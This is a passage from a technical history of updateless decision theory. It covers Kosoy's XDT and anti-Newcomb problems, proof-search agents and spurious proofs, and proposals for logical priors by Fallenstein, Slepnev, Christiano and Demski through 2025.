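All these variants need a formal description of P, and a human programmer can't write a formal model of herself into her program. Kosoy planned to replace P with an average over all theories of physics that contain the agent's hardware.

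### What counts as the correct choice

Kosoy used the name XDT for the correct decision theory, whatever it turns out to be. She expected an XDT agent to take both boxes even when the predictor simulates XDT, although the second box is then empty. The payoffs would be:

| The predictor simulates | UDT player | XDT player | Player who always takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
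| An XDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A commenter, Manfred, objected that an XDT agent could get the million in the second case by taking one box, since the simulation would then do the same. Kosoy answered that the correct algorithm is the one a rational precursor should build. The precursor knows that XDT takes both boxes and can't change this, so one box will be empty whatever it builds, and an XDT agent does as well as any other agent.

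By this standard, XDT always does at least as well as any other player in the same row, while UDT gets $1,000 less than XDT in the first row. But a UDT agent gets $1,000,000 in its own anti-Newcomb problem, while an XDT agent gets only $1,000 in its own. The precursor's argument, that the contents of the box are already settled, is also the one two-boxers have always given. Someone who rejects it for the player's choice has little reason to accept it for the builder's.

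### Problems built against an algorithm

Another commenter, KnaveOfAllTrades, thought the anti-Newcomb problem was a poor objection because a similar one could be made against any algorithm. For any algorithm, one can describe a world in which a proton beam destroys every computer that starts to run it. The algorithm fails in that world, but the failure is not evidence about its quality.

Kosoy replied that the proton beam responds to the algorithm, while in her problem the payoff depends only on the decision. Any player who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, and any player who takes one gets $1,000,000. So the problem is fair in Slepnev's sense, and his agent was supposed to do well on fair problems.

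She then pointed out that her opponents could build a fair version, in which the predictor simulates XDT and penalizes the player for making the same decision. A deterministic XDT agent is always penalized, while others can avoid it. She proposed letting the agent use random bits, because if XDT chooses uniformly at random, every player is equally likely to match it. A commenter, V_V, answered that the predictor could penalize a particular probability distribution instead. For the hardest version of this problem, Kosoy needed random bits that all copies of the agent share and the predictor can't see, like a password from the precursor. V_V thought this defeated the purpose of having a predictor.

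Random bits don't help in drnickbone's ten-box problem. Whatever probabilities an agent uses, it picks at least one of the ten boxes with a probability of 10% or less, and the money is in such a box. So the agent wins at most one time in ten, while a player who works out which box holds the money always wins.

For modal agents, Fallenstein had already turned the 2012 argument into a theorem. For any modal decision theory T, the fixed-point theorem shows that there is a problem that refers to what T does on that problem. A player who does what T does gets the second-best outcome, and a player who does anything else gets the best. The payoff depends only on the action, yet T gets the second-best outcome and some other modal theory gets the best.

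Fallenstein also proved that for every provably fair modal problem, there is a finite set of true axioms that modal UDT can add to PA to get the best outcome. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because adding axioms produces a different agent, which has an "evil" problem of its own. So a fair problem on which UDT loses isn't enough to show that source code is the wrong kind of identity, since any replacement also loses on some fair problem. Kosoy's stronger point is that the builder knows the simulation won't change, but the builder's agent ignores this.

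### Copies by design and by coincidence

V_V defended quining mainly by arguing that it lets an agent cooperate with its copies. An agent can't predict its own output, but if it finds its own code elsewhere, it can infer that the copy will do whatever the agent does. V_V expected an agent to lose this ability if it identified itself by its origin instead.

Kosoy disagreed. If two agents have precursors in symmetrical positions, supposing that one precursor built a cooperator implies that the other did too, so the agents cooperate. They wouldn't cooperate with a copy that exists by coincidence, but she thought this was right, because a precursor that ran UDT itself wouldn't build a UDT agent for such an encounter.

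Whether she is right depends on what the copy responds to. Suppose an unrelated programmer happened to write the same program, and this copy chooses its move assuming that it faces a UDT agent. With Critch's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a UDT player gets 2 against it, and a player built to defect gets 3. But if the copy reads its opponent's actual code, it may defect against a player built to defect, who then gets only 1. The programs designed by Barasz and colleagues respond to the opponent's actual code, whether or not it matches their own, so it doesn't matter whether a match is a coincidence.

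Dai recalled an old unsolved problem, with in mind two AIs from different civilizations that meet in space and must each decide whether to arm. If most agents in the universe are UDT agents, each should cooperate with a randomly chosen opponent. People haven't yet built such an agent, so they might then do better to build one that defects. Under Kosoy's theories, they should do so if the other agents' moves don't depend on what people build.

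The commenters in 2012 had found a related problem with telling copies apart. Alice and Bob are the same program except for a code comment giving the program's name, and the predictor in the anti-Newcomb problem simulates Alice. Bob could notice the comment, conclude he isn't the simulated agent, and take both boxes. But if he treats every such difference as a reason to act differently, he and Alice will no longer cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

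One commenter argued that Bob can do both, because the two situations differ in more than the comment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob look at each other, so their positions are symmetrical. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the simulated Alice looks at Alice, and only Bob sees a difference. drnickbone replied that slight variations of the problem rule out such strategies. The original post had also pointed out that each version of the theory has a matching problem on which it does worse than other versions. For Bob, the predictor in that problem simulates Bob.

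### Reasoning about the builder

Dai raised a technical worry about Kosoy's proposal. An agent with more computing power than its precursor could simulate P and see exactly what P built. It would then have to work out what would follow if P had built something else, even though it knew P had not. Dai had hoped that a decision theory could avoid this kind of reasoning.

The problem is easy to see in a proof-searching version of Kosoy's agent. Suppose a short program P prints the agent's code. If π is some other program, PA has a short proof that P doesn't print π, so it proves "P prints π implies utility() = u" for every u. Slepnev's agent can make the premise of its theorem true by acting on the theorem, but Kosoy's agent can't change what P printed, whatever it returns.

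Kosoy suggested that the agent evaluate each possibility with only as much computing power as P had, since P can't simulate itself. The agent could use the rest of its computing power to compare more possibilities. That may work, but it depends on a theory of logical uncertainty, which she assumed in her formulas.

Fallenstein similarly objected that Kosoy's formulas condition expectations on logical facts without defining what this means, so people can argue about what her agents would do but can't prove it. Kosoy agreed that fully specified models were better. Another commenter under *Identity and quining in UDT* defended quining on these grounds, since it lets researchers use provability logic to calculate what an agent does. Although some questions lie outside that logic, the commenter called it "a good lamppost" to search under for now. This is a good reason to study agents that quine,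 but it doesn't support the claim that source code is what makes an agent itself.

### Agents that can't read their own code

People don't know their own source code, if they have any. Three of Kosoy's variants (the lookup table, the delayed program, and the program that begins by giving a certain output) were also meant to work for agents that don't know their source code.

The question had come up in other LessWrong discussions. One proposal defined the consequences of "my choosing A" as whatever follows if everything with the same experiences and memories chooses A. Someone objected that he and Bob might have identical memories while he had hidden software installed that would make him defect. He suggested that perhaps one should ask instead whether the reasoning that leads to defection would also occur to Bob and convince him.

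Even an agent that quines has to assume that the text it reconstructs is its real code. If someone changes that text but leaves the rest of the agent alone, the agent will reason about the wrong program. The participants in that discussion found no way for the agent to detect the change without an outside device that reads its real code back to it.

Nate Soares, Fallenstein's co-author, separates a person from the person's decision algorithm in *Notes on can you control the past*. He imagines Omicron, a predictor who can't work out what you will draw on a sheet of paper but can easily tell whether you will take one box in Newcomb's problem. What you draw may depend on the wind on your face and your latest train of thought. If you reduce Newcomb's problem to a simple abstract choice, Omicron can run the algorithm you use to decide without running you.

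Kosoy later reached a similar answer. In late 2021 she and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework for agents that learn about a physical world of which they are part, which she explained on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022). When she afterwards reconsidered the role of quining in this framework, she decided that people's ignorance of their own code wasn't really an issue. Under the theory, a person should follow a procedure that can obtain its own code by quining, even though the person can't obtain theirs. In effect, the person runs an agent inside themselves that has the person's goals and beliefs. If the aim is only to judge how intelligent an agent is, only the judge needs the agent's code.

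This works to the extent that the person does what the procedure returns. Hidden software that makes someone defect would still defeat it, because a predictor who examines the whole person would foresee the defection. Dai still counted agents that don't know their own code as an open problem in decision theory. Someone replied that "decision" may just be a vague concept, and that a person can ask what to expect if their brain goes through the process they call deciding to do X.

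Kosoy also had a new idea about the anti-Newcomb problem. More than one program can satisfy the same self-referential definition, so the theory doesn't pick out a single agent. The version the predictor simulates loses to a two-boxer, but another version might do as well as the two-boxer. This is close to Bob's escape in 2012, and drnickbone's point about matching problems still applies, because the predictor can simulate the other version instead. Modal agents can't escape this way, because any two solutions of the agent's equation are provably equivalent.

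*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a more recent related problem, in which the predictor examines a program drawn at random, which may or may not be the player's. With Newcomb's payoffs and N equally likely programs, taking only the second box raises the chance that it is full by 1/N, which is worth $1,000,000/N. When N is above 1,000, that is less than the $1,000 in the first box, so the player should take both. But a player who learns that the predictor drew the player's own program faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and has reason to take only the second box. The post says it is unclear whether this is a flaw in UDT, but reports that the problem temporarily confused several smart people.

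By about 2023 Kosoy was working mainly on agents that play the same game many times. In a repeated Newcomb problem, almost any reasonable learning algorithm learns to take only the second box, because it finds the million there when it does. If the predictor instead always simulated a fixed UDT agent, the box would be full whatever the learner did, so it would learn to take both. It wouldn't need its own source code to learn either policy. Ordinary learning algorithms still fail at counterfactual mugging. Games in which programs meet only once and read each other's code are harder still, because a learner would first have to learn from many other encounters what source code means. Kosoy believed this problem had a solution but had only vague ideas about what it was.

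## 2010 to 2026: how much of the mathematical intuition module proof search supplies

Kosoy's agents needed probabilities for logical facts. So did Dai's original formula, which left them to the mathematical intuition module. Slepnev's 2010 program uses no probabilities at all. Compared with the design in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, its parts look like this:

| Part | Dai's design, 2009 | Slepnev's program, 2010 |
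|---|---|---|
| Programs the agent cares about | A list ⟨P1, P2, …⟩ | One program, utility() |
| Utility | A function U of how all the programs run | The number that utility() returns |
| Input and policy | An input X; in UDT1.1, a choice among whole mappings from inputs to outputs | No input, so a mapping is a single action |
| Beliefs about consequences | A probability distribution P_Y for every output Y | Action-utility theorems with proofs within the limit |
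| Value of an output | The expected utility Σ P_Y(E) · U(E) | The highest proved u, or nothing if the search finds no theorem |
| Choice | The output with the highest expected utility | The action with the highest proved utility, or a default |

Having only one program costs the agent little, because a designer can put several into utility() and return their weighted average. For example, this is counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, where action 1 means paying and action 2 means refusing:

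```
def utility():
    heads = 0 if agent() == 1 else 100
    tails = 10100 if agent() == 1 else 100
    return (heads + tails) / 2
```

PA easily proves that action 1 leads to 5,050 and action 2 to 100, the values Dai's formula gives, so the agent pays. The agent can therefore handle a coin toss if someone writes the odds into the code, but it can't handle uncertainty about what the code itself computes.

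An action-utility theorem serves as a distribution that puts probability 1 on a single value. Slepnev's program therefore supplies the distribution Dai had to assume for any action where its search finds such a theorem. The agent has no distribution at all for the other actions.

### A payoff that depends on a digit of pi

Suppose that action 1 pays 40, and that the payoff for action 2 depends on a digit of pi so far out that no proof within the limit can settle it:

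```
def utility():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 40
    return 0 if pi_digit(10**30) == 7 else 100
```

Here pi_digit(n) calculates the nth decimal digit of pi. The calculation would eventually end, so PA does prove what action 2 leads to, but the proof is far too long. The agent finds the theorem that action 1 leads to 40, finds none about action 2, and returns 1. Someone who considers all ten digits equally likely would value action 2 at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and take it.

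The agent would still choose action 1 if only a 7 paid 100, even though the expected value of action 2 would then be 10. It would choose action 1 even if that action paid −1,000, because it prefers any action with a proven utility to one without. Nesov's idea of comparing ranges fixes the −1,000 case, since 0 and 100 are both better than −1,000. But to compare a guaranteed 40 with "0 or 100", the agent needs a probability. With the original payoffs, where a 7 pays 0, action 2 is better if the chance of a 7 is below 60%.

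A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* tried to get such numbers from the proof search. The agent would also accept theorems with an extra assumption X, such as "if X and agent() = a, then utility() = u", and give more weight to those with a shorter X. In the example, action 2 leads to 0 if the digit is 7 and to 100 if it isn't. These two assumptions are about equally long, so weighting by length alone would give action 2 a value of about 50, not 90.

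Slepnev found a worse problem. X could be "false", which is short and implies every utility. Another commenter suggested a logic without explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies everything. A third wanted to allow only assumptions about the result of one function in the world program, fact(). This excludes "false", but the agent then needs to know how likely each result is. The commenter proposed that it use a prior or "magically infer" the probabilities, which is what the mathematical intuition module was meant to do.

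### Why it isn't enough for beliefs to be true

A designer could also give the agent a function that returns a probability for any logical statement, and have the agent maximize expected utility. But the designer would need a way to tell good functions from bad ones. In August 2010, Fallenstein described a function that gives little probability to false statements and still misleads the agent. He had once thought that such functions could be scored by how much probability they give to false statements.

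In his example, action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5. The function gives a probability of 99% to each of these statements:

- agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1
- agent() = 2 implies utility() = 5

If the remaining 1% of probability for action 1 isn't on a high utility, action 1 looks worth about 1, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because its premise is false and the second because it describes what happened.

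A stricter test, which also penalizes doubt about true statements, doesn't help. Suppose the possible utilities are 1, 5 and 1,000, and the function gives probability 1 to every true implication and 0 to every false one. If the agent returns 2, all three implications about action 1 are true. Weighting each utility by its probability and adding them up gives 1 + 5 + 1,000 = 1,006 for action 1, against 5 for action 2, so the agent should have returned 1. But if it returns 1, action 2 gets 1,006, against 1,000 for action 1. So no function can be perfectly truthful about this agent. Fallenstein had added up the probabilities because an action can't have two different utilities, but several material implications with the same false premise can all be true at once.

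Slepnev replied that the mathematical intuition module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because a true statement need not be provable. He thought the distinction between truth and provability might be central to decision theory. It explains why his own agent is safe in Fallenstein's example. The statement "agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1000" can be proved in a few lines, so the search finds the proof, whatever else is true of action 1.

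A good mathematical intuition module should be confident of any statement with a short proof. This isn't enough to ensure that an agent takes the better action. The March 2012 agent took the worse one because it found a valid proof.

After discussing the module with Dai and thinking about it for some time, Slepnev believed the idea could not work, because proving that it worked would require assuming the module was well behaved in far too many ways. People's mathematical intuition isn't well behaved in those ways. This is a strong reason not to expect a proof that the module works, but a weaker reason to give up on it, since people still make sensible bets about mathematics with badly behaved intuitions.

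### Agents that simulate each other by accident

Dai kept the module but changed the agent's queries to it. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reprints a message he sent to a mailing list in January 2011 about two UDT agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Agent A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, agent B has vastly more time, and both know this. While B is working out the consequences of its moves, it will probably simulate A and so prove what A does. Whichever move that is, B does better by defecting against it. So B defects, but only because it had enough time to learn A's move. Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem.

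Slepnev's agent has the same weakness. Once A's move is provable well within B's limit, B can also prove that defecting pays more.

Dai thought that A and B should each rewrite themselves as a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. If B then finds a proof that A has become K, it can easily prove that A will defect unless B becomes K too, so the discovery no longer gives B a reason to defect.

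In the theory he called UDT2, the agent therefore chooses which program to become, and when. The module runs continuously, and the agent interrupts it at intervals to query, for every program T, what would follow from becoming T now. One of these programs keeps thinking and queries the module again later. The agent becomes the program with the highest expected utility.

This makes thinking time part of the decision. In a Newcomb variant that Dai had proposed in April 2010, the predictor simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts "only the second box" if the simulation has chosen that box by then. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps. An agent with a high proof limit would still be searching when the simulation ended, so it would find the second box empty. In another variant, each of a million boxes contains $1 million except the one the predictor expects the agent to choose, so the agent does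 better if it is unpredictable. Dai thought UDT2 solved both but left out the details.

UDT2 still assumes a module that can evaluate the consequences of becoming any program at any time, which is more than the 2009 module had to do. It doesn't replace proof search with a more definite method. Dai wrote that he hadn't formulated the theory precisely, and when he reposted the message he was "not very happy with it".

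### A prior over logical worlds

Fallenstein proposed an actual source of probabilities in August 2012, in *A model of UDT with a concrete prior over logical statements*. He had been trying to construct problems in which a program has to decide whether to rewrite itself. The existing agents were little use for this because they break down when they cannot prove what an action leads to.

His method starts with all the sentences of PA up to some enormous length. A *logical world* labels each of these sentences true or false, in any combination. The agent goes through a fixed, even larger number of PA's theorems and removes every world they rule out. The remaining worlds are equally likely, so the probability of a sentence is the fraction of them in which it is true.

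For the digit of pi, suppose the only sentences are "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1", and so on up to 9. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them true or false, each describing a world. PA has a short proof that exactly one of the sentences is true, which leaves ten worlds. The digit is 7 in one of the ten, so action 2 is worth 90.

With the full set of sentences, the numbers needn't be as neat. A commenter pointed out that a long statement of the form "P or Q or R or …" is easier to satisfy than a short one, so worlds in which such statements are true should perhaps have a higher probability. Fallenstein agreed that equal weights, which he had chosen for lack of a better idea, might cause some systematic bias.

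The agent then chooses a mapping from inputs to outputs, as in UDT1.1:

1. It lists all the possible mappings.
2. If there is a mapping m for which "the agent follows m" has probability 0, it follows m. This is the chicken rule in terms of probabilities.
3. Otherwise it calculates an expected utility for each m. The chance of a utility u is P(utility() = u | the agent follows m).
4. It follows the mapping with the highest expected utility.

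(There can be several candidates for the physical world, each with its own utility program. Step 3 then averages over them.)

Step 2 never takes effect if PA is sound. One of the logical worlds labels every sentence correctly, and PA then can't rule that world out. If the agent followed m because of step 2, "the agent follows m" would be true in that world, so its probability would not be 0. The conditional probabilities in step 3 are always defined, so the division of 0 by 0 that troubled Soares and Fallenstein in 2015 doesn't arise.

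The method also agrees with proof search when proof search succeeds. If PA proves early enough that following m leads to u, no remaining world combines m with a different utility, so the method assigns u a probability of 1.

It also has a proof limit. With the sentences fixed, checking enough theorems would eventually reveal what the agent does, and every mapping except one would have probability 0. So the agent has to use probabilities from some way before that point. Near the cutoff, a world in which the agent takes a rejected action may remain possible only because its refutation is slightly too long, and nothing guarantees that the payoffs in such a world are reasonable.

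Slepnev asked whether the probabilities converge as the limits grow, and whether they depend on how the sentences are written. Fallenstein could show that they converge as the number of theorems grows, but could not show this when the length of the sentences grows too, and suspected that a strange enough notation could distort them badly. Another commenter thought the post avoided the hard part, which was reconciling probabilities based on short proofs with certainties based on long ones. Fallenstein replied that he hadn't been trying to solve that. He wanted a definition of expected utility under logical uncertainty that was precise enough to prove something about.

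*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* uses Fallenstein's formalism to assign values to actions but does not specify an algorithm for choosing them. *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) develops a similar idea, defining a prior over first-order theories and showing how to approximate it.

### The coin that is a digit of pi

Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) discusses a new version of counterfactual mugging for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical facts. Omega looks at a distant binary digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $100. If it is 1, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it were 0. An agent that can't compute the digit gives each case a probability of 1/2 and pays, but an agent to which the digit is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 refuses.

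But if the weaker agent could build a more powerful one, it would build one that pays. So it seems an agent should keep its builder's probabilities, even about mathematics it has since worked out. Scott Garrabrant gave another argument for paying. The prediction may involve simulating the agent and making it believe the digit is 0, so the agent can't be sure its own calculation is right.

Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2013. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* records what he and Paul Christiano tried there. They wanted an agent that would pay Omega but still calculate the digit if someone offered a simple bet on it. For this they needed probabilities for theories that might be inconsistent in ways the builder hadn't noticed.

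An initial attempt was to build theories at random by adding one axiom at a time, or its negation, and checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. This process can get stuck because the axiom and its negation may each lead to a contradiction through a short proof.

Next, they scored each theory by how many randomly chosen consistency checks it would pass. They said that A "counterfactually implies" B if the best theory containing both scores as high as the best theory containing A. By this definition, PA counterfactually implies both that PA is consistent and that it is inconsistent, since adding either statement to PA as an axiom leaves a consistent theory.

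In the third attempt, the agent generates random texts, with longer ones less likely, and discards those that aren't valid proofs. To evaluate action a, it considers only proofs of statements of the form "agent() = a implies utility() = u". The probability of each u is the fraction of these proofs that end in it. For the action the agent takes, every proof in a sound theory gives the same utility, so that utility has probability 1. For other actions, the probabilities depend on both genuine and spurious proofs, which can give different utilities.

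If each extra symbol halves a text's probability, for example, a spurious proof of 310 symbols has 1/1,024 of the weight of an honest proof of 300. The honest utility then has a probability of about 99.9%. Slepnev expected spurious proofs to be long because they have to simulate the agent, but the one he had published the year before uses Löb's theorem instead. When a long computation makes the honest proof much longer than a spurious one, the sampling would overwhelmingly favour the spurious proof, if one exists for this agent.

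The method also works for inconsistent theories. The agent can combine proofs from PA plus "the digit is even" with proofs from PA plus "the digit is odd". One of the two theories is inconsistent, but this hardly matters if the proofs that exploit the contradiction are very long.

An agent that did only this would bet on the digit without calculating it. Slepnev and Christiano therefore had the agent choose a program to run, an idea they took from UDT2. One option is a program that calculates the digit and then bets. It is easy to prove in the "even" theory that this program bets on even and wins, and in the "odd" theory that it bets on odd and wins, so it looks good in both. Slepnev called the result UDT1.5 instead of giving it a new major version number, in case it turned out to be wrong.

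UDT1.5 replaces the search for the best theorem with a random sample of theorems. It still needs a list of theories and a weight for each. Slepnev's claim that it behaves correctly on the pi problem depends on "a suitable prior".

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), by Abram Demski, offers a different prior because Demski didn't think the workshop's prior had the properties he wanted. His prior builds a random theory by drawing sentences one at a time and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The consistency check uses a version of provability logic in which a program can decide whether sentences are consistent. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

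With this prior, learning that PA proves something has the same effect whether the proof comes from the agent's own theorem prover or from another computer running the same logic. Slepnev liked the attempt but was suspicious of the agent updating on a statement's provability instead of its truth. Demski answered that an updateless agent has no reason to trust whatever its future self proves, so it would remove a built-in rule that forced it to.

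Demski's prior also has gaps. He hadn't shown that its probabilities become fully consistent as the proofs accumulate. A long, failed search for a proof should also lower a statement's probability, but the construction doesn't ensure this.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher outside this group, raised the same problem about *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed. In that theory, an agent considers what would happen if the mathematical function behind its decision had a particular output. Schwarz had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He disagreed with the theory's verdicts and also complained that it never explains how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves listed this as the main open question.

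Schwarz pointed out that mathematicians regularly suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If functional decision theory works this way, taking both boxes would mean that the second box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. He added in passing that the difference between truth and provability "won't help".

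Proof search does help Slepnev's agent. An impossible output implies every utility, but if the search found a proof that such an output implies an enormous utility, the agent would choose that output, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the search never finds such a proof. Schwarz's remark is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it is a fair criticism of a theory meant to cover all decisions, because proof search protects only an agent considering its own actions, and only when the non-spurious proofs are short enough.

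Schwarz's next worry was about probability. An agent that supposes an impossible output is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so the agent is certain of the axioms but not of something that follows from them, which classical probability doesn't allow. Fallenstein's prior accepts this conflict with classical probability and gives the supposition a definite meaning. It assigns probabilities consistently across a finite set of worlds, some of which contain contradictions that only a very long proof would reveal.

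Schwarz also asked what stays fixed when an agent imagines the theory recommending a different act. Say the theory in fact recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that the theory recommends A in the first, does the theory still recommend B′ in the second? If not, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. Unlike UDT1, UDT1.1 avoids this question for a single agent, because each mapping it considers specifies an output for every input.

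He wondered why the supposition had to be mathematical. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which might have been true. This works well for people. But a program that has its own source code knows exactly which kind of agent it is, so it would have to imagine a different program in its place. It would then have to decide whether a predictor such as agent2() changes as well, which is the same difficulty the replacement trick had.

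### Expected utility without proofs

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define updateless agents without any proof search. They write the agent's policy as π*, so that π*(o) is its action after observation o. UDT1 then becomes

π*(o) = the action a that maximizes E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here E is the expected utility according to the agent's prior. In UDT1.1, the agent instead compares E(u | π* = π) for every complete policy π. The paper uses quining to handle the self-reference in the definition of π*.

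In this approach, "I do a" is an ordinary uncertain statement in the agent's own language, so the agent can suppose that it takes an action it won't take. This works as long as the agent doesn't already know its own policy. Slepnev's agent was in a similar position, since it couldn't prove which action it would take before taking it.

The paper asks when such an agent would want to rewrite itself. Earlier work on this question used agents that had to prove that their successors were safe, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to such proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because a policy that includes rewriting is worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without it.

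UDT1 needs stronger assumptions because it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to having pressed red the first time, its expected payoff in dollars is 5r for pressing red again and 10(1 − r) for pressing green. So it presses red whenever r is above 2/3, although pressing green twice would have been better.

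Demski and colleagues assume there are no such traps, then prove that UDT1 has no incentive to rewrite itself as long as each rewrite changes only one response. They also assume that the agent can judge the value of its future choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that the assumption is strong.

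The prior also remains an assumption. The natural candidate is *logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent would keep using them to judge its policies.

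Demski and colleagues use a coin of unknown bias to show what they want instead. Omega tosses the coin a few times as a demonstration, then plays counterfactual mugging with it, asking for $10 on heads and paying $100 on tails. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible set of demonstration tosses, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and treat the coin as fair. An updateless agent with a good prior over coins gets both cases right. An agent uncertain about mathematics should likewise use what it has calculated unless it has a good reason not to, but nobody has constructed a prior that ensures this.

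It isn't even clear what such an agent observes. Thinking longer changes its probabilities without giving it new facts, so Demski and colleagues treat its entire state of belief as the observation. But at any moment, logical induction has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is far longer than any sentence on the list. The agent therefore has no probability for the sentence that describes its observation.

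Sam Eisenstat devised a modification, so far unpublished, that extends the probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would then be enough for a version of UDT1. One is that an agent confident that every number has some property should be just as confident that a particular number has it, even if the sentence about that number is too long for the agent to have considered.
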